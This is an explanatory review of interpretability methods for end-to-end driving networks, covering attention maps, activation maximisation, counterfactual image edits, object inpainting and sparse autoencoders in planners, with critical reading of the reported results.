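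Suppose two equally active feature maps have four positions each. If both put all their activation on the same position, the larger of the two values at each position is 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the loss is −1. If both spread it evenly, the larger value is 0.25 at every position, and the loss is again −1. If they concentrate it on two different positions, the loss is −2, the lowest possible. Training therefore favours feature maps that are compact and don't overlap.

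Mirzaie and Rosenhahn tested the resulting controller by letting it drive in CARLA. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and falls with every infraction.

| Test | Score without diversity loss | Score with diversity loss |
|---|---|---|
| TCP, LAV routes | 53.1 | 61.9 |
| TransFuser (camera and lidar), LAV routes | 19.7 | 29.6 |
| TCP, public CARLA Leaderboard | 58.6 | 70.7 |

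On the LAV routes, a standard set of test drives, TCP's average route completion rose from 88% to 98% and red-light violations fell from 0.04 to 0.01 per kilometre, but stop-sign violations rose from 0.09 to 0.14 per kilometre. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn attribute this increase to painted stop markings that become visible late, and to the original TCP's slow, hesitant driving, which often met the simulator's stopping rule by accident. On the Leaderboard, whose routes are secret, stop-sign violations fell from 0.48 to 0.17 per kilometre.

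The improvement looks less secure in their test of the loss's weight:

| Weight of the diversity loss | Driving score, LAV routes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.9 |
| 0.05 | 55.6 |
| 0.005 | 48.2 |
| 0.0005 | 44.0 |
| 0.00005 | 60.4 |
| 0.000005 | 52.7 |

Four of the six weights gave a lower score than TCP without the loss, though the last of the four was only just below it. The scores also go up and down instead of rising to a peak. If the diversity loss caused the differences, one would expect neighbouring weights to give similar results. Luck in training probably plays a large part, since published Leaderboard scores for TCP also vary widely. Its developers reported 69, but another group's reproduction reached only 48. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn repeated the test drives but don't report repeated training runs. They also chose the weight on the LAV routes, so the Leaderboard result is better evidence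 that their final network drives well. To find out whether the loss caused the improvement, they would need to train several networks with it and several without.

### Did the maps become tidier?

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn compared the networks' maps using EigenCAM, which draws the dominant pattern of activity in the trained encoder without using the control head. They checked the maps against boxes around pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. In one town, the map's coverage of the boxes' area rose from 9% to 30%, and it rose by at least as large a factor in three others. The share of the highlighted area inside the boxes stayed at 1% to 2%.

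Both can be true only if the highlighted area grew, probably to about three times its former size. The map's overlap with the road surface also rose, from 1–2% to 30–41%. So the new maps cover more of what matters, but also more of everything else. This fits the formula, which makes each feature map compact but spreads the set of maps over as many places as possible. The individual feature maps may well have become sparser even though the combined picture a person sees did not.

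They also correlated the total brightness of the map with the steering. For the control branch, the correlation was 0.12 with the diversity loss and −0.22 without it, and they interpret the positive correlation as a sign of better focus. But positive steering means a right turn, and there is no obvious reason why a good map should be brighter in right turns than in left ones. Squaring the correlations shows that brightness accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in steering with the loss and 5% without it. For the trajectory branch, it accounted for 3.5% with the loss and 0.4% without it. None of these figures explains much about how the network steers.

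### Where a network draws information, and how it uses it

A map with a few bright spots may not identify the few parts of the scene that caused the decision, though engineers often assume it does. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested this assumption on networks that classify text. Attention usually weights internal features, and the features at each position may already contain information from many words. The researchers found only a weak link between a position's features and the word at that position, whether or not the attention was sparse, so sparse weights didn't identify a small set of influential words. According to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), sparse attention in these experiments also agreed less with other measures of importance than ordinary attention did.

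The same could happen in a driving network, since each position in Kim and Canny's grid depends on a large part of the image. One version of the Attentional Bottleneck hints at this. Its attention layer also used information from neighbouring positions, and the bright areas tended to lie between objects instead of on them.

A network can avoid this mixing by selecting part of the image before it computes any features. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (2022) tested such "hard" attention, in which a classifier receives exactly one patch. The classifier chose the relevant patch more reliably but classified less accurately. A driving network limited to one patch would also have trouble at a junction where a pedestrian and a red light both matter.

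Another option is to set a limit on the loss of accuracy in advance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes SPARTAN, a network that models how objects in a scene affect one another. Its training penalises the number of attention connections, provided that it still predicts as well as a version without the penalty. Applied to a planner, this would replace trial-and-error tuning of the loss weight with a stated limit on how much worse the planner may become.

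Even a map that marks the right region doesn't show why the network responds to it. Suppose two controllers brake behind a van, and the van is the only bright region on both maps. One brakes because the van is growing larger in the image, and the other because its brake lights are on. Their maps are identical, but only the second controller will hit a stopped van with broken lights. To tell them apart, an engineer has to edit the image, for instance by switching off the brake lights without changing the van's size.

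The position of a bright spot can also carry information by itself. In the Attentional Bottleneck, z includes a code for each position, so the attention layer could learn to highlight a bare patch of road on the left whenever the car should give way. The planner would then respond to the position of the spot and not to the features of the asphalt there. The map would be sparse, and hiding the patch might change the decision, but the reason for giving way would lie in the layers that computed the weights. An engineer could check for this by keeping the attention weights fixed and replacing the features at the bright spot with those of another patch of road. If the car still gives way, the position of the spot was enough to produce the decision.

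## Finding out what a learned feature stands for

To find out whether a unit responds to a van's brake lights or to its growing size in the image, an engineer can generate the picture that activates the unit most, search recorded drives for the frames that activate it most, or edit a frame and see how the unit's activation changes.

### Activation maximisation

Activation maximisation starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whatever direction raises a chosen unit's activity fastest. The gradient gives that direction, as it does for some saliency maps. The program is looking for the image x that maximises

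a(x) − λR(x),

where a(x) is the unit's activity, R(x) is a penalty on unnatural images, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

The activity of a hidden unit in ALVINN rises with a weighted sum of the pixels, so among all images with the same sum of squared pixel values, the one that activates the unit most has the same pattern as its weights. Pomerleau's drawings of the weights were therefore already activation-maximising pictures. In a deep network, the image that most activates a unit depends on many layers at once, so a program has to search for it.

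Without a penalty, the search tends to end in noisy patterns that activate the unit strongly but look like nothing recognisable. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019) lists the usual remedies. One is to penalise total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, which removes speckle, and another is to blur the image slightly at every step. A stronger remedy is to train a second network, a generator, to turn short lists of numbers into realistic images, and then search over the lists instead of the pixels.

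These remedies all make the picture easier to recognise, but they also add content that doesn't come from the unit. A generator trained only on daytime drives will produce a daylight scene even if the unit responds most strongly to headlights in the dark.

### Synthesising an input for a steering output

Maximising PilotNet's output gives a picture for the sharpest possible right turn, and minimising it gives one for the sharpest left turn. Both may lie far outside ordinary driving. For anything in between, the engineer has to choose a target t and minimise

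(f(x) − t)² + λR(x).

With t = 0.005, the program looks for an image that makes PilotNet steer as if for a right-hand bend with a 200-metre radius. With t = 0, it looks for an image that makes PilotNet steer straight ahead, which is less informative because a blank image might also produce zero. For a planner that scores candidate trajectories, the engineer could maximise the difference between two candidates' scores.

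Rupprecht and colleagues found that on controllers trained by reinforcement learning, ordinary activation maximisation produced images far from any valid game screen, even with all the usual penalties. They therefore trained a generator on 10,000 frames recorded while the controller played, and searched over its 100 input numbers. The search could target the value the controller gives to one action, such as braking, or a low value for even the best action, which finds situations where the controller predicts a poor outcome for every action.

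In Seaquest, a submarine game, many of the pictures showed the submarine running out of oxygen, whichever action Rupprecht and colleagues had chosen to maximise. Surfacing is the only sensible action then, so they suspected that the controller hadn't learned to surface. When they watched it play, the submarine was lost mostly because it ran out of oxygen.

The generator was also tested by having controllers play from its redrawn frames instead of the real ones. In Pong the average score stayed at 14, but in Q*bert it fell from 64 to 31. The redrawn Q*bert frames must have lacked something the controller needed, and synthesised pictures from the same generator would probably lack it too.

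Rupprecht and colleagues also applied the method in a driving simulator, which seems to be one of very few uses of activation maximisation on a driving controller. Work on steering networks more often displays feature maps for existing frames. For example, *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning* (2020) shows such maps for three driving behaviours and reports that high activity marked areas where the car can't drive, or their edges. So there is little direct evidence about how well synthesised pictures would explain a network like PilotNet, and the method's failures on game-playing networks are a reason for caution.

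### Can the pictures be trusted?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a synthesised picture can have nothing to do with how a unit handles real images. They first built a network to deceive the viewer. They took a photo classifier with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. They then added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image, and three more units that amount to

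B = max(0, D − kE), C = max(0, F − k(1 − E)), A = B + C,

where k is very large. For a photograph, B is zero and A equals F. For a synthesised image, C is zero and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in every real photograph, but activation maximisation draws a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues did this to the whole last layer and could give each unit any picture they liked, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

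Geirhos and colleagues also used a second trick, which needed no classifier. Synthesised images activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so an added unit with a high threshold stays inactive on photographs but determines the picture that activation maximisation produces. They used this to make all 512 units in one layer of another network produce nearly the same picture, with no loss of accuracy. A company could in principle use such tricks to hide a fault from a regulator, though Geirhos and colleagues say this may rarely be plausible.

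Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered network. If a synthesised "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They scaled similarity so that photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The synthesised pictures scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where the activity from a synthesised cat was no closer to that from a real cat than the activity from a pizza was, and scored higher only in the last third.

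There is also a proven limit on what feature visualisation can reveal. Suppose an engineer has the images that activate a unit most and least, knows how active the unit is for each, and wants to predict its activity for a new image. For neural networks in general, no method of interpreting the two images can guarantee an error smaller than half the unit's range, and she could guarantee an error no larger than that by always guessing the midpoint.

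The problem arises even with two pixels. Let x₁ be the brightness of a lane line and x₂ that of a guard rail, both between 0 and 1. One unit computes 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and another computes 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both are most active when line and rail are white and least active when they are black, so their pictures are identical, yet one follows the line and the other the rail. (The ALVINN shortcut avoids this because it limits the squared brightness of the whole image. With a separate limit on each pixel, the best picture shows only the sign of each weight.)

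Some of these criticisms have reasonable answers. The deception requires someone to tamper with the network. The proof concerns a guarantee for every possible function, and an engineer usually knows more about a unit than its two extreme images. The test on the unaltered network is harder to dismiss, although it covered only the last layer of one photo classifier. A picture with strange textures might still show the right object. Geirhos and colleagues accept this objection for the early layers, but not for the middle and later ones, which are supposed to respond to parts of objects and complex concepts.

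They still call the pictures useful, and recommend them for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it. Rupprecht and colleagues used theirs this way in Seaquest. They also recommend running their similarity test on any new visualisation method. For a steering network, an engineer could compare, layer by layer, the activity caused by a synthesised right-hand bend with that caused by real right-hand and left-hand bends.

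### Recorded scenes that activate a unit most

Geirhos and colleagues also advise always combining synthesised pictures with real examples. To find these, an engineer runs recorded drives through the network, notes the unit's activity in every frame, and looks at the frames where it was most active. At 30 frames per second, the top 20 could all come from the same second of driving, so she should keep only the top frame from each drive.

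The images are real, so the engineer doesn't have to worry that the network processes them in some unusual way. But they can suggest a narrower meaning than the feature has. Suppose the 20 strongest frames for PilotNet's feature 41 all show a red traffic light close to the car, and the engineer names the feature "red light". The feature may respond to any bright red patch in the upper half of the image, and nearby traffic lights may simply be the brightest red patches in the recordings. The tail lights of a tall lorry or a red shop sign might activate it half as strongly, which is too weak to reach the top 20. In a network that also controls the brakes, that weaker activation might still be enough to slow the car, and the engineer wouldn't know that a shop sign could cause braking.

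Twenty frames out of 100,000 are only 0.02% of the recording. A better sample would include frames from the whole range of the unit's activity and frames with red lights in which the unit stays inactive. If every red light in the recordings hangs above a stop line, even a good sample can't show which of the two the unit responds to, so the engineer has to create an image with only one of them. Real examples can also be manipulated, as researchers did in work that Geirhos and colleagues cite.

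### STEEX and the smallest change of appearance

Searching over single pixels doesn't produce useful counterfactual images, because the program finds imperceptible noise that reverses the network's decision but tells the viewer nothing. Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, in *STEEX*, therefore search over the inputs of a generator:

1. A segmentation network labels every pixel of the original frame with one of 20 classes, such as road, car or building.
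2. An encoder summarises the appearance of each class c as a list of numbers, z⁰_c.
3. A generator redraws the frame from the labels and the lists.
4. The program adjusts the lists for 100 steps to change the decision.

In the last step it minimises

−log p + λ Σ ‖z_c − z⁰_c‖²,

where p is the probability that the network gives to the opposite decision when it sees the redrawn frame, the z_c are the adjusted lists, and λ is 0.3. The labels stay fixed, so objects can change colour or texture but can't move.

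Jacob and colleagues tested this on a classifier that judges from one frame whether a car can move forward or has to stop or slow down. The program found an edit that reversed the decision in more than 99.5% of cases, but that doesn't show that the edits are good explanations. The edits often changed the colour of a traffic light or the brake lights of the car in front, so the classifier uses those cues.

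An engineer can also restrict the edits to a single class. When Jacob and colleagues allowed changes only to the traffic lights in one scene, the classifier's decision switched from "stop" to "move forward" even though a stopped car blocked the way. When they allowed changes only to buildings, red gleams on the façades switched the decision to "stop" and green ones switched it to "move forward". This reliance on façades resembles the mistake with feature 41, although they tested the whole classifier rather than a single unit. Someone who looked only at the frames with the most confident "stop" decisions would probably have seen traffic lights and brake lights, and missed the façades.

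### OCTET and moving objects

*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) dropped the fixed layout. Its generator builds a street scene from 40 "blobs", each with a position, scale, aspect ratio and angle, and a list of numbers for its appearance. The generator learns the blobs without labels, and after training each one tends to match a separate element of the scene. *OCTET* can therefore move a car closer, remove it or add another.

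OCTET also measures the size of an edit by adding up absolute changes instead of squared ones. With squares, changing one number by 3 counts as 9, while changing three numbers by 1 each counts as only 3, so the program tends to make many small edits. With absolute values both count as 3, so spreading a change over several objects no longer lowers the total. This makes the result easier to interpret. In one STEEX image, a traffic light turned green and a car's brake lights went off, which left it unclear whether both changes were necessary.

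The classifiers in this test predicted whether a car could move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. OCTET showed that the distance to the car in front and its brake lights affected the "move forward" and "stop" predictions, and that a continuous line on the road affected the "turn left" prediction. In one scene, the classifier didn't predict "stop" although the car ahead seemed to have its brake lights on. Adding a second car with its brake lights on changed the prediction. Zemni and colleagues describe this result as unexpected and possibly worth investigating.

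They also ran the study that Zablocki's slides describe, in which counterfactual images helped people find a planted flaw. The same 40 people then predicted the classifier's answers for new frames, without any explanations. Those who had seen counterfactual images earlier were right 70% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the others (p = 0.0028), so the images taught people something general about the classifier.

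Unlike these classifiers, a steering network has no yes-or-no decision to reverse, so an engineer would have to replace −log p with the squared difference between the predicted steering angle and a chosen one. She could then search for the smallest edit that moves the steering five degrees to the left.

She would also have to check how the redrawn frame affects the steering before making any edit. Both generators redraw the entire image, and Jacob and colleagues note that this slightly alters regions they did not choose to change. If redrawing alone shifts the steering by two degrees, part of the final change does not come from the edit. OCTET reduces this problem by adjusting the redrawn frame until it produces nearly the same internal features in the classifier as the original. Even then, it finds one edit that is enough to change the decision, and other edits might work just as well.

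### Removing objects one at a time

A simpler edit is to delete one object and fill in the background behind it (inpainting). *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) used inpainting to show that image classifiers and segmentation networks change their predictions when objects in the surroundings are removed. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a driving method that looks for risky objects by checking whether removing an object changes the decision from "Stop" to "Go".

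Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, applied inpainting to Alpamayo 1, an open NVIDIA model that combines vision, language and trajectory planning. They took the frame with the most objects from each of 210 recorded scenes in Boston and Singapore. An image generator removed one object at a time, which gave 3,062 edited frames. The model draws several possible trajectories at random for each frame, so Panda and colleagues averaged them and measured the shift

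(1/T) Σ ‖p′ₜ − pₜ‖,

where pₜ and p′ₜ are the points at time step t on the average trajectories before and after the removal, and T is the number of steps.

| Object removed | Number | Average shift (metres) | How often it caused the largest shift in its scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 | 19.1% |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 | 16.4% |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 | 7.7% |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 | 7.9% |
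| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 | 5.0% |

Removing traffic lights shifted the trajectory more than removing cars did, although lights take up far less of the image. Removing a red light shifted it by 0.76 metres on average and removing a green one by 0.23, though the colour was clear for only 119 of the 531 lights. This difference would be expected if the model responds to the signal. Other results make less sense. In one scene a tennis racket mattered most, and in another a pedestrian who had already crossed the road ranked above one stepping into the car's path.

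The rankings were also unstable. Panda and colleagues ran the model three times with different random seeds, and only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank within their scene. Of the objects in the top three, 39.7% stayed there. (These figures come from the paper's table. The text gives different values for some of them and still has the placeholder "X, Y m" for the bus shift.) Panda and colleagues conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object and processes the scene more as a whole.

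Random variation in the trajectories could explain much of this instead. Running the model twice on the same unedited frame would show how large a shift arises by chance. Several other results also look like noise. Removing an object brought the model's best trajectory closer to the human driver's in 49.3% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Panda and colleagues also report that the largest shift in a scene averaged 2.4 standard deviations above the scene's mean, and take this as a sign that something in the scene had a disproportionate influence. But with about 15 objects per scene, the largest shift would average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean even if the shifts were drawn at random from an exponential distribution.

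Class averages are more trustworthy, because noise should affect red and green lights about equally. The effects of buses and trucks are harder to judge, because removing a large object means inventing a large part of the image. Repainting an equally large patch of empty road would show how much of the shift comes from the repainting. The model received one still image from the front camera, with all other cameras blacked out, so it may drive differently under normal conditions.

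Panda and colleagues then compared the model's internal activity before and after each removal, using 1 minus the cosine similarity, which is zero when two lists of numbers are proportional. In the language layers, the difference stayed near zero until layer 15. By layer 35 it had risen to about 0.06 for buses and 0.02 for trucks, but it stayed close to zero for cars.

In the vision layers the difference was about −0.0000001, which they interpret as the inpainted region being more consistent with itself than the original. That can't be right, because cosine similarity never exceeds 1, so the difference can't be negative. A value this small is probably a rounding error. The features also hardly changed where a bus had been removed, which is strange and may mean the measurement was faulty.

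Panda and colleagues also checked whether a large change at the point where the language layers pass information to the trajectory layers goes with a large change in the trajectory's accuracy. They split both measures at the median. Both changes were large in 33% of cases and both small in another 33%, compared with 25% each if the two were unrelated. In about 17% of cases, the accuracy changed a lot although almost nothing had changed at that point. They think the influence took another route through the model, but random variation in the trajectories could again be part of the reason.

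As they acknowledge, comparisons like these measure how much the activity changes but not why, so an engineer can't learn from them what any feature stands for. She can get closer by editing the image while watching a single unit. For feature 41, she could paint out the traffic light and check that the unit's activity falls. She could then put a red shop sign in its place, and if the activity returns, "red light" is the wrong name for the feature. Researchers test the features of sparse autoencoders in a similar way.

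## Sparse autoencoders and linear probes inside driving models

A unit like feature 41 often has no single accurate name because it responds to several unrelated things. This tends to happen when a network has more features to represent than units. The network can then store each feature as a direction in the layer's activity, which is a particular mixture of many units, with different features sharing units. Researchers call this superposition.

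Suppose a layer has two units and has learned four features, each with its own mixture:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Heavy rain | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Cyclist | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| Open motorway | −0.6 | −0.8 |

Unit 1 becomes more active for both red lights and rain, so the frames that activate it most include some of each. A red light of strength 2 in rain of strength 1 gives the activity (2, 1), and an engineer can't interpret either number by itself.

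The scheme works only if few features are active at the same time. If the features for a red light and an open motorway were equally active, they would cancel out and leave both units at zero, but this does little harm because the two rarely occur in the same scene.

### Unmixing a layer's activity

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features. It is a shallow network with one hidden layer, and it learns to output its own input, which is the activity x of one layer in the frozen deep network. It works in three steps:

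1. The encoder computes a score for each hidden unit, Wx + b.
2. A top-k rule keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, along with any negative ones. The result is the sparse code z.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by that unit's direction and adds the results, x̂ = Dz.

Training minimises the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖². Some versions replace the top-k rule with a penalty on the size of the code.

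Suppose an encoder has found the four directions in the table. For the activity (2, 1), the red-light score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The scores for rain, cyclist and motorway are 1, −1 and −2. With k = 2, the code keeps the red light at 2 and the rain at 1, and the decoder rebuilds (2, 1) exactly. With k = 1, the code keeps only the red light, and the decoder rebuilds (1.2, 1.6). The squared error is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a fifth of the activity's squared length.

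Unlike CW-Net's concepts, a sparse autoencoder's features are learned without labels. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels, and warns that its features may not be an exhaustive list. An engineer still has to name the features, usually from the recorded scenes that activate them most, so a name can be too narrow, as "red light" was for feature 41.

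### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is an unusual surrogate because it reconstructs a layer's activity rather than the computation that produced it. A transcoder also has an encoder, a sparse code and a decoder, but it receives a layer's input and learns to reproduce the layer's output. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) calls the transcoder a "functional substitute" for the original module. In PilotNet, a transcoder could replace one of the fully connected layers. Each of the transcoder's hidden units would have one set of weights for the pattern it detects and another for what it adds to the layer's output.

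*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared a transcoder with an autoencoder on a test network whose true features were known. The transcoder's normalised squared error was 0.01, against 0.038 for the autoencoder. Its output directions also matched the true ones better, with an average cosine similarity of 0.709 against 0.465. According to the paper, an autoencoder can reconstruct a network's activity well from features that the network doesn't use.

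*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a transcoder can also mislead, because it may predict the original layer's output through a different computation and then fail on unfamiliar data. One proposed remedy is to penalise differences between the transcoder's derivatives and the layer's, so that both also respond similarly to small changes in input. Most of this work concerns language models. A literature search found no driving study that uses a transcoder, although the method would suit a control head well.

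### Four clusters in a single-camera planner

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (October 2026), Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a planner they had built to be easy to study. The planner uses one front camera, and a frozen vision network turns each image into 1,024 lists of features, one for each patch of the image. Four seconds of the car's past motion and a route command (straight, left or right) form a separate list of 384 numbers, called the query. Four transformer blocks then update the query with information from the image.

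The final query produces 50 candidate trajectories, each five seconds long. A scorer predicts each one's average distance from the path the human driver took, and the planner picks the one with the smallest predicted distance. On recorded drives from Waymo, the chosen trajectory was off by 1.40 metres on average, slightly less than for three comparable planners.

All the planner's information about the scene passes through the query, which makes it a sensible place for an autoencoder. Gagvani and colleagues trained one on the query after each block, with 384 hidden units of which 24 could be active at a time. An autoencoder this size can't list more features than the query has dimensions, so if the planner relies heavily on superposition, some of the features must still be mixed. The paper doesn't report how accurately the autoencoders reconstruct the query.

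To look for clusters among the features after the last block, Gagvani and colleagues first dropped those active in fewer than 0.5% or more than 50% of scenes. They then linked any two of the remaining 258 whose on-off patterns had a correlation of at least 0.35. This produced four clusters with 64, 36, 34 and 27 features. The scenes that activated them most showed slow driving straight ahead, slow left turns, fast driving straight ahead and slow right turns. A different clustering method put 94% of the features in the same groups, but lowering the correlation threshold to 0.20 merged nearly all the features into one cluster.

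The program then assigned every scene to its most active cluster and labelled each cluster with the most common route command among its scenes. The labels matched the actual command in 98.3% of scenes. Accuracy was 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns.

The 98.3% is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered "straight" would have scored roughly 78% to 89%. The three separate accuracies imply that this share of the scenes had that command. More importantly, the command and the car's past speed are both inputs to the planner. The clusters show that the query still contains these inputs in an easily readable form, but not that the planner worked out the route from the image.

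### How much comes from the camera

Gagvani and colleagues ran the planner on 9,000 images, each with all three route commands and two past motions, one for a stopped car and one for a car moving steadily at about 6 metres per second. They then used an analysis of variance to measure how much of the variation in the features each input accounted for.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route command | 26.1% |
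| Past motion | 24.0% |
| Command and motion together | 16.9% |
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image and command together | 7.2% |
| Image and motion together | 6.9% |
| All three together | 4.4% |

The image alone accounts for 14.3%, which is how much the features differ between images after averaging over the six combinations of command and motion. Interactions between the image and the command or motion account for another 18.5%. A feature that rises for a red light only when the car is moving would contribute to this second share, because the image's effect depends on the past motion.

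About a third of the variation involves the image, and two thirds comes from the command and the past motion. Gagvani and colleagues emphasise the image's share, and they are right that the features don't merely copy the other inputs. But the other two thirds matter just as much when naming features. A feature that is active in pictures of junctions may have little to do with what a junction looks like, because cars at junctions are often slow and about to turn.

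The command would probably account for a smaller percentage of the variation in ordinary driving, because the test used each command equally often, whereas most recorded scenes have the command "straight". The percentages also don't measure importance, since a feature that changes only when a child steps into the road would contribute almost nothing to the total variation.

### Edited images and steered features

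Gagvani and colleagues looked for features that respond to the image by editing it and keeping the other inputs fixed. They ran an object detector and a vision-language model on 1,000 scenes to find plausible changes, then used an image generator to make 615 edits. These included 193 green lights turned red, 145 added pedestrians and 46 added stop signs. In one published example, changing the lights to red strongly altered a few features and made the planner stop instead of driving on. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the planned path.

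The generator sometimes changed too much. In one case it added a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted some parked cars. As with STEEX, part of the change in a feature may therefore come from the redrawing.

Gagvani and colleagues next intervened on the features themselves. They raised one feature at a time, turned the altered code back into a query, and let the planner continue from there. Some features worked almost like control knobs. For example, raising feature 137 by the largest amount increased braking in every scene tested, by an average of 0.7 standard deviations.

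If a feature rises when a green light turns red, raising it by hand should make the car brake. Among the features that responded most to the edits, the effect was in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between the two effects was 0.172, so one explains about 3% of the variation in the other. Gagvani and colleagues call the alignment "consistently positive". It was positive for the three kinds of edit they plotted, but weak.

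Correlations in ordinary scenes were also an unreliable guide to the effect of raising a feature. For braking, a feature's natural correlation gave the right direction in 57% of cases. For path curvature, it did so in only 40%, which is worse than chance. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports a similar gap in language models between how interpretable a feature is and how useful it is for steering. One possible reason is that features normally change in groups, so raising one alone produces a query the planner has never received.

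### Better trajectory choices, by a few centimetres

Gagvani and colleagues also used the features to correct the planner's choices. They trained a small adapter network that uses the sparse code, the candidate trajectory and its original score to predict the scorer's error. Adding this prediction to the score reduced the chosen trajectory's average error by 3.44%, or about 5 centimetres, and improved its average rank among the 50 candidates from 16.7 to 15.6.

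Two controls show how much of this gain came from the sparse features. An adapter given the raw query instead of the sparse features reduced the error by 2.74%. Another adapter, whose encoder was the same size but started from random weights and learned only to correct the scores, reduced it by 2.86%. Most of the gain therefore came from adding an adapter of any kind, and the sparse autoencoder contributed roughly one additional centimetre. The paper doesn't report variation across repeated training runs, so even that centimetre could be partly due to chance.

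The encoder computes the sparse code from the query, so the code can't contain information that the query lacks. At best, it makes the query's information easier for the adapter to use. That would be useful, but it isn't evidence that the features have the meanings people gave them.

### An autoencoder in front of the scores

In *Driving the Wrong Way* (July 2026), Motzkus and Bernhard placed their autoencoder later in the computation. They studied two existing planners, GTRS and iPad, which compute a separate list of features for each candidate trajectory and then score it. The autoencoder goes between these two steps, so two candidates in the same scene can have different codes, and an engineer can compare the winner with a rejected trajectory. In Gagvani and colleagues' planner, by contrast, all 50 candidates come from the same query.

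GTRS is the easier of the two to interpret because it has separate output heads for different parts of the score, such as avoiding collisions, staying in the drivable area, obeying traffic lights and making progress.

Motzkus and Bernhard trained 12 autoencoders on GTRS and measured how well each one rebuilt the original features. One measure, explained variance, is nearly the same as the fidelity score for surrogates, but it is computed on a layer's activity instead of the steering. They also had GTRS choose trajectories from the rebuilt features and computed its driving score on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded drives. The table shows the five plain top-k autoencoders.

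| Hidden units | Active at once | Explained variance | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder | – | – | 0.524 |
| 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| 256 | 64 | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 99.0% | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.552 |

Reconstructing the activity closely did not guarantee the same driving. The version with 128 units reconstructed the features better than the one with 64 but drove much worse. The version with 256 units had the highest explained variance of the five but still lost about 5% of the original driving score. A small error can change which candidate the planner selects, as with nearly equal Q-values in policy distillation. The last of the five versions outperformed the original planner, although improving it was not a goal.

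Motzkus and Bernhard chose the version with 256 units for the rest of the study. Its individual units followed the car's speed, acceleration and route command most closely, whereas the larger versions spread this information over several units. It also had no "dead" units, meaning units that never become active. But 64 units are active for each trajectory, so the explanation of even a single decision is long.

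### Tracing features to scores

Motzkus and Bernhard named features after the scenes that activated them most strongly, grouped similar features, and computed heat maps for individual ones. Several features responded to a car ahead, but they differed in the distance, type and colour of car they responded to most strongly. The researchers warn that heat maps can be misleading, since a feature may represent something with no location, such as the weather or the lighting.

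They then used circuit analysis, which looks for the small set of internal connections responsible for a particular behaviour. Here a connection runs from a feature to one of the scoring heads. Testing each one exactly would take too many runs, so the program begins with an estimate,

influence ≈ slope × (feature's value − its average value),

where the slope is how much the head's output changes per unit of the feature. If a feature is at 3 in some scene, averages 1, and has a slope of −0.1 for the collision score, its estimated influence is −0.2. For the features with the largest estimates, the program sets the feature to its average, recomputes the output, and records the actual change. It finally keeps only the connections whose effect exceeds a chosen fraction of the strongest effect on the same head.

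The "car ahead" features affected every head, including the one for traffic lights. In a repeat of the analysis for trajectories that would probably hit the car ahead, these features had a much stronger influence on the collision heads, as they should. Motzkus and Bernhard think the link to traffic lights is a correlation learned from the data, because a close car in front often means that both cars are waiting at a junction.

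That is plausible, but the feature's name could also be incomplete. If the feature responds to a car ahead and partly to the junction, the traffic-light head may be using information it should use. An engineer could check by adding a red light to the image without changing the car ahead and seeing whether the feature's activation changes.

The circuit also covers only the last part of the planner, from features to scores, and doesn't show how the camera inputs produced the features. To study that step, Motzkus and Bernhard removed whole inputs and found that switching off iPad's rear camera changed no features. The planner had apparently learned not to use that camera, which an engineer would want to know before relying on it.

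### Suppressing three features

The circuit analysis identified feature 177, which had a negative influence on several heads. Motzkus and Bernhard permanently set it and two features closely correlated with it to zero, then reran the benchmark.

| Measure | All features active | Three suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
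| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The new overall score is also higher than the original planner's 0.524. This is good evidence that the three features influence the planner's choices, and it required no retraining.

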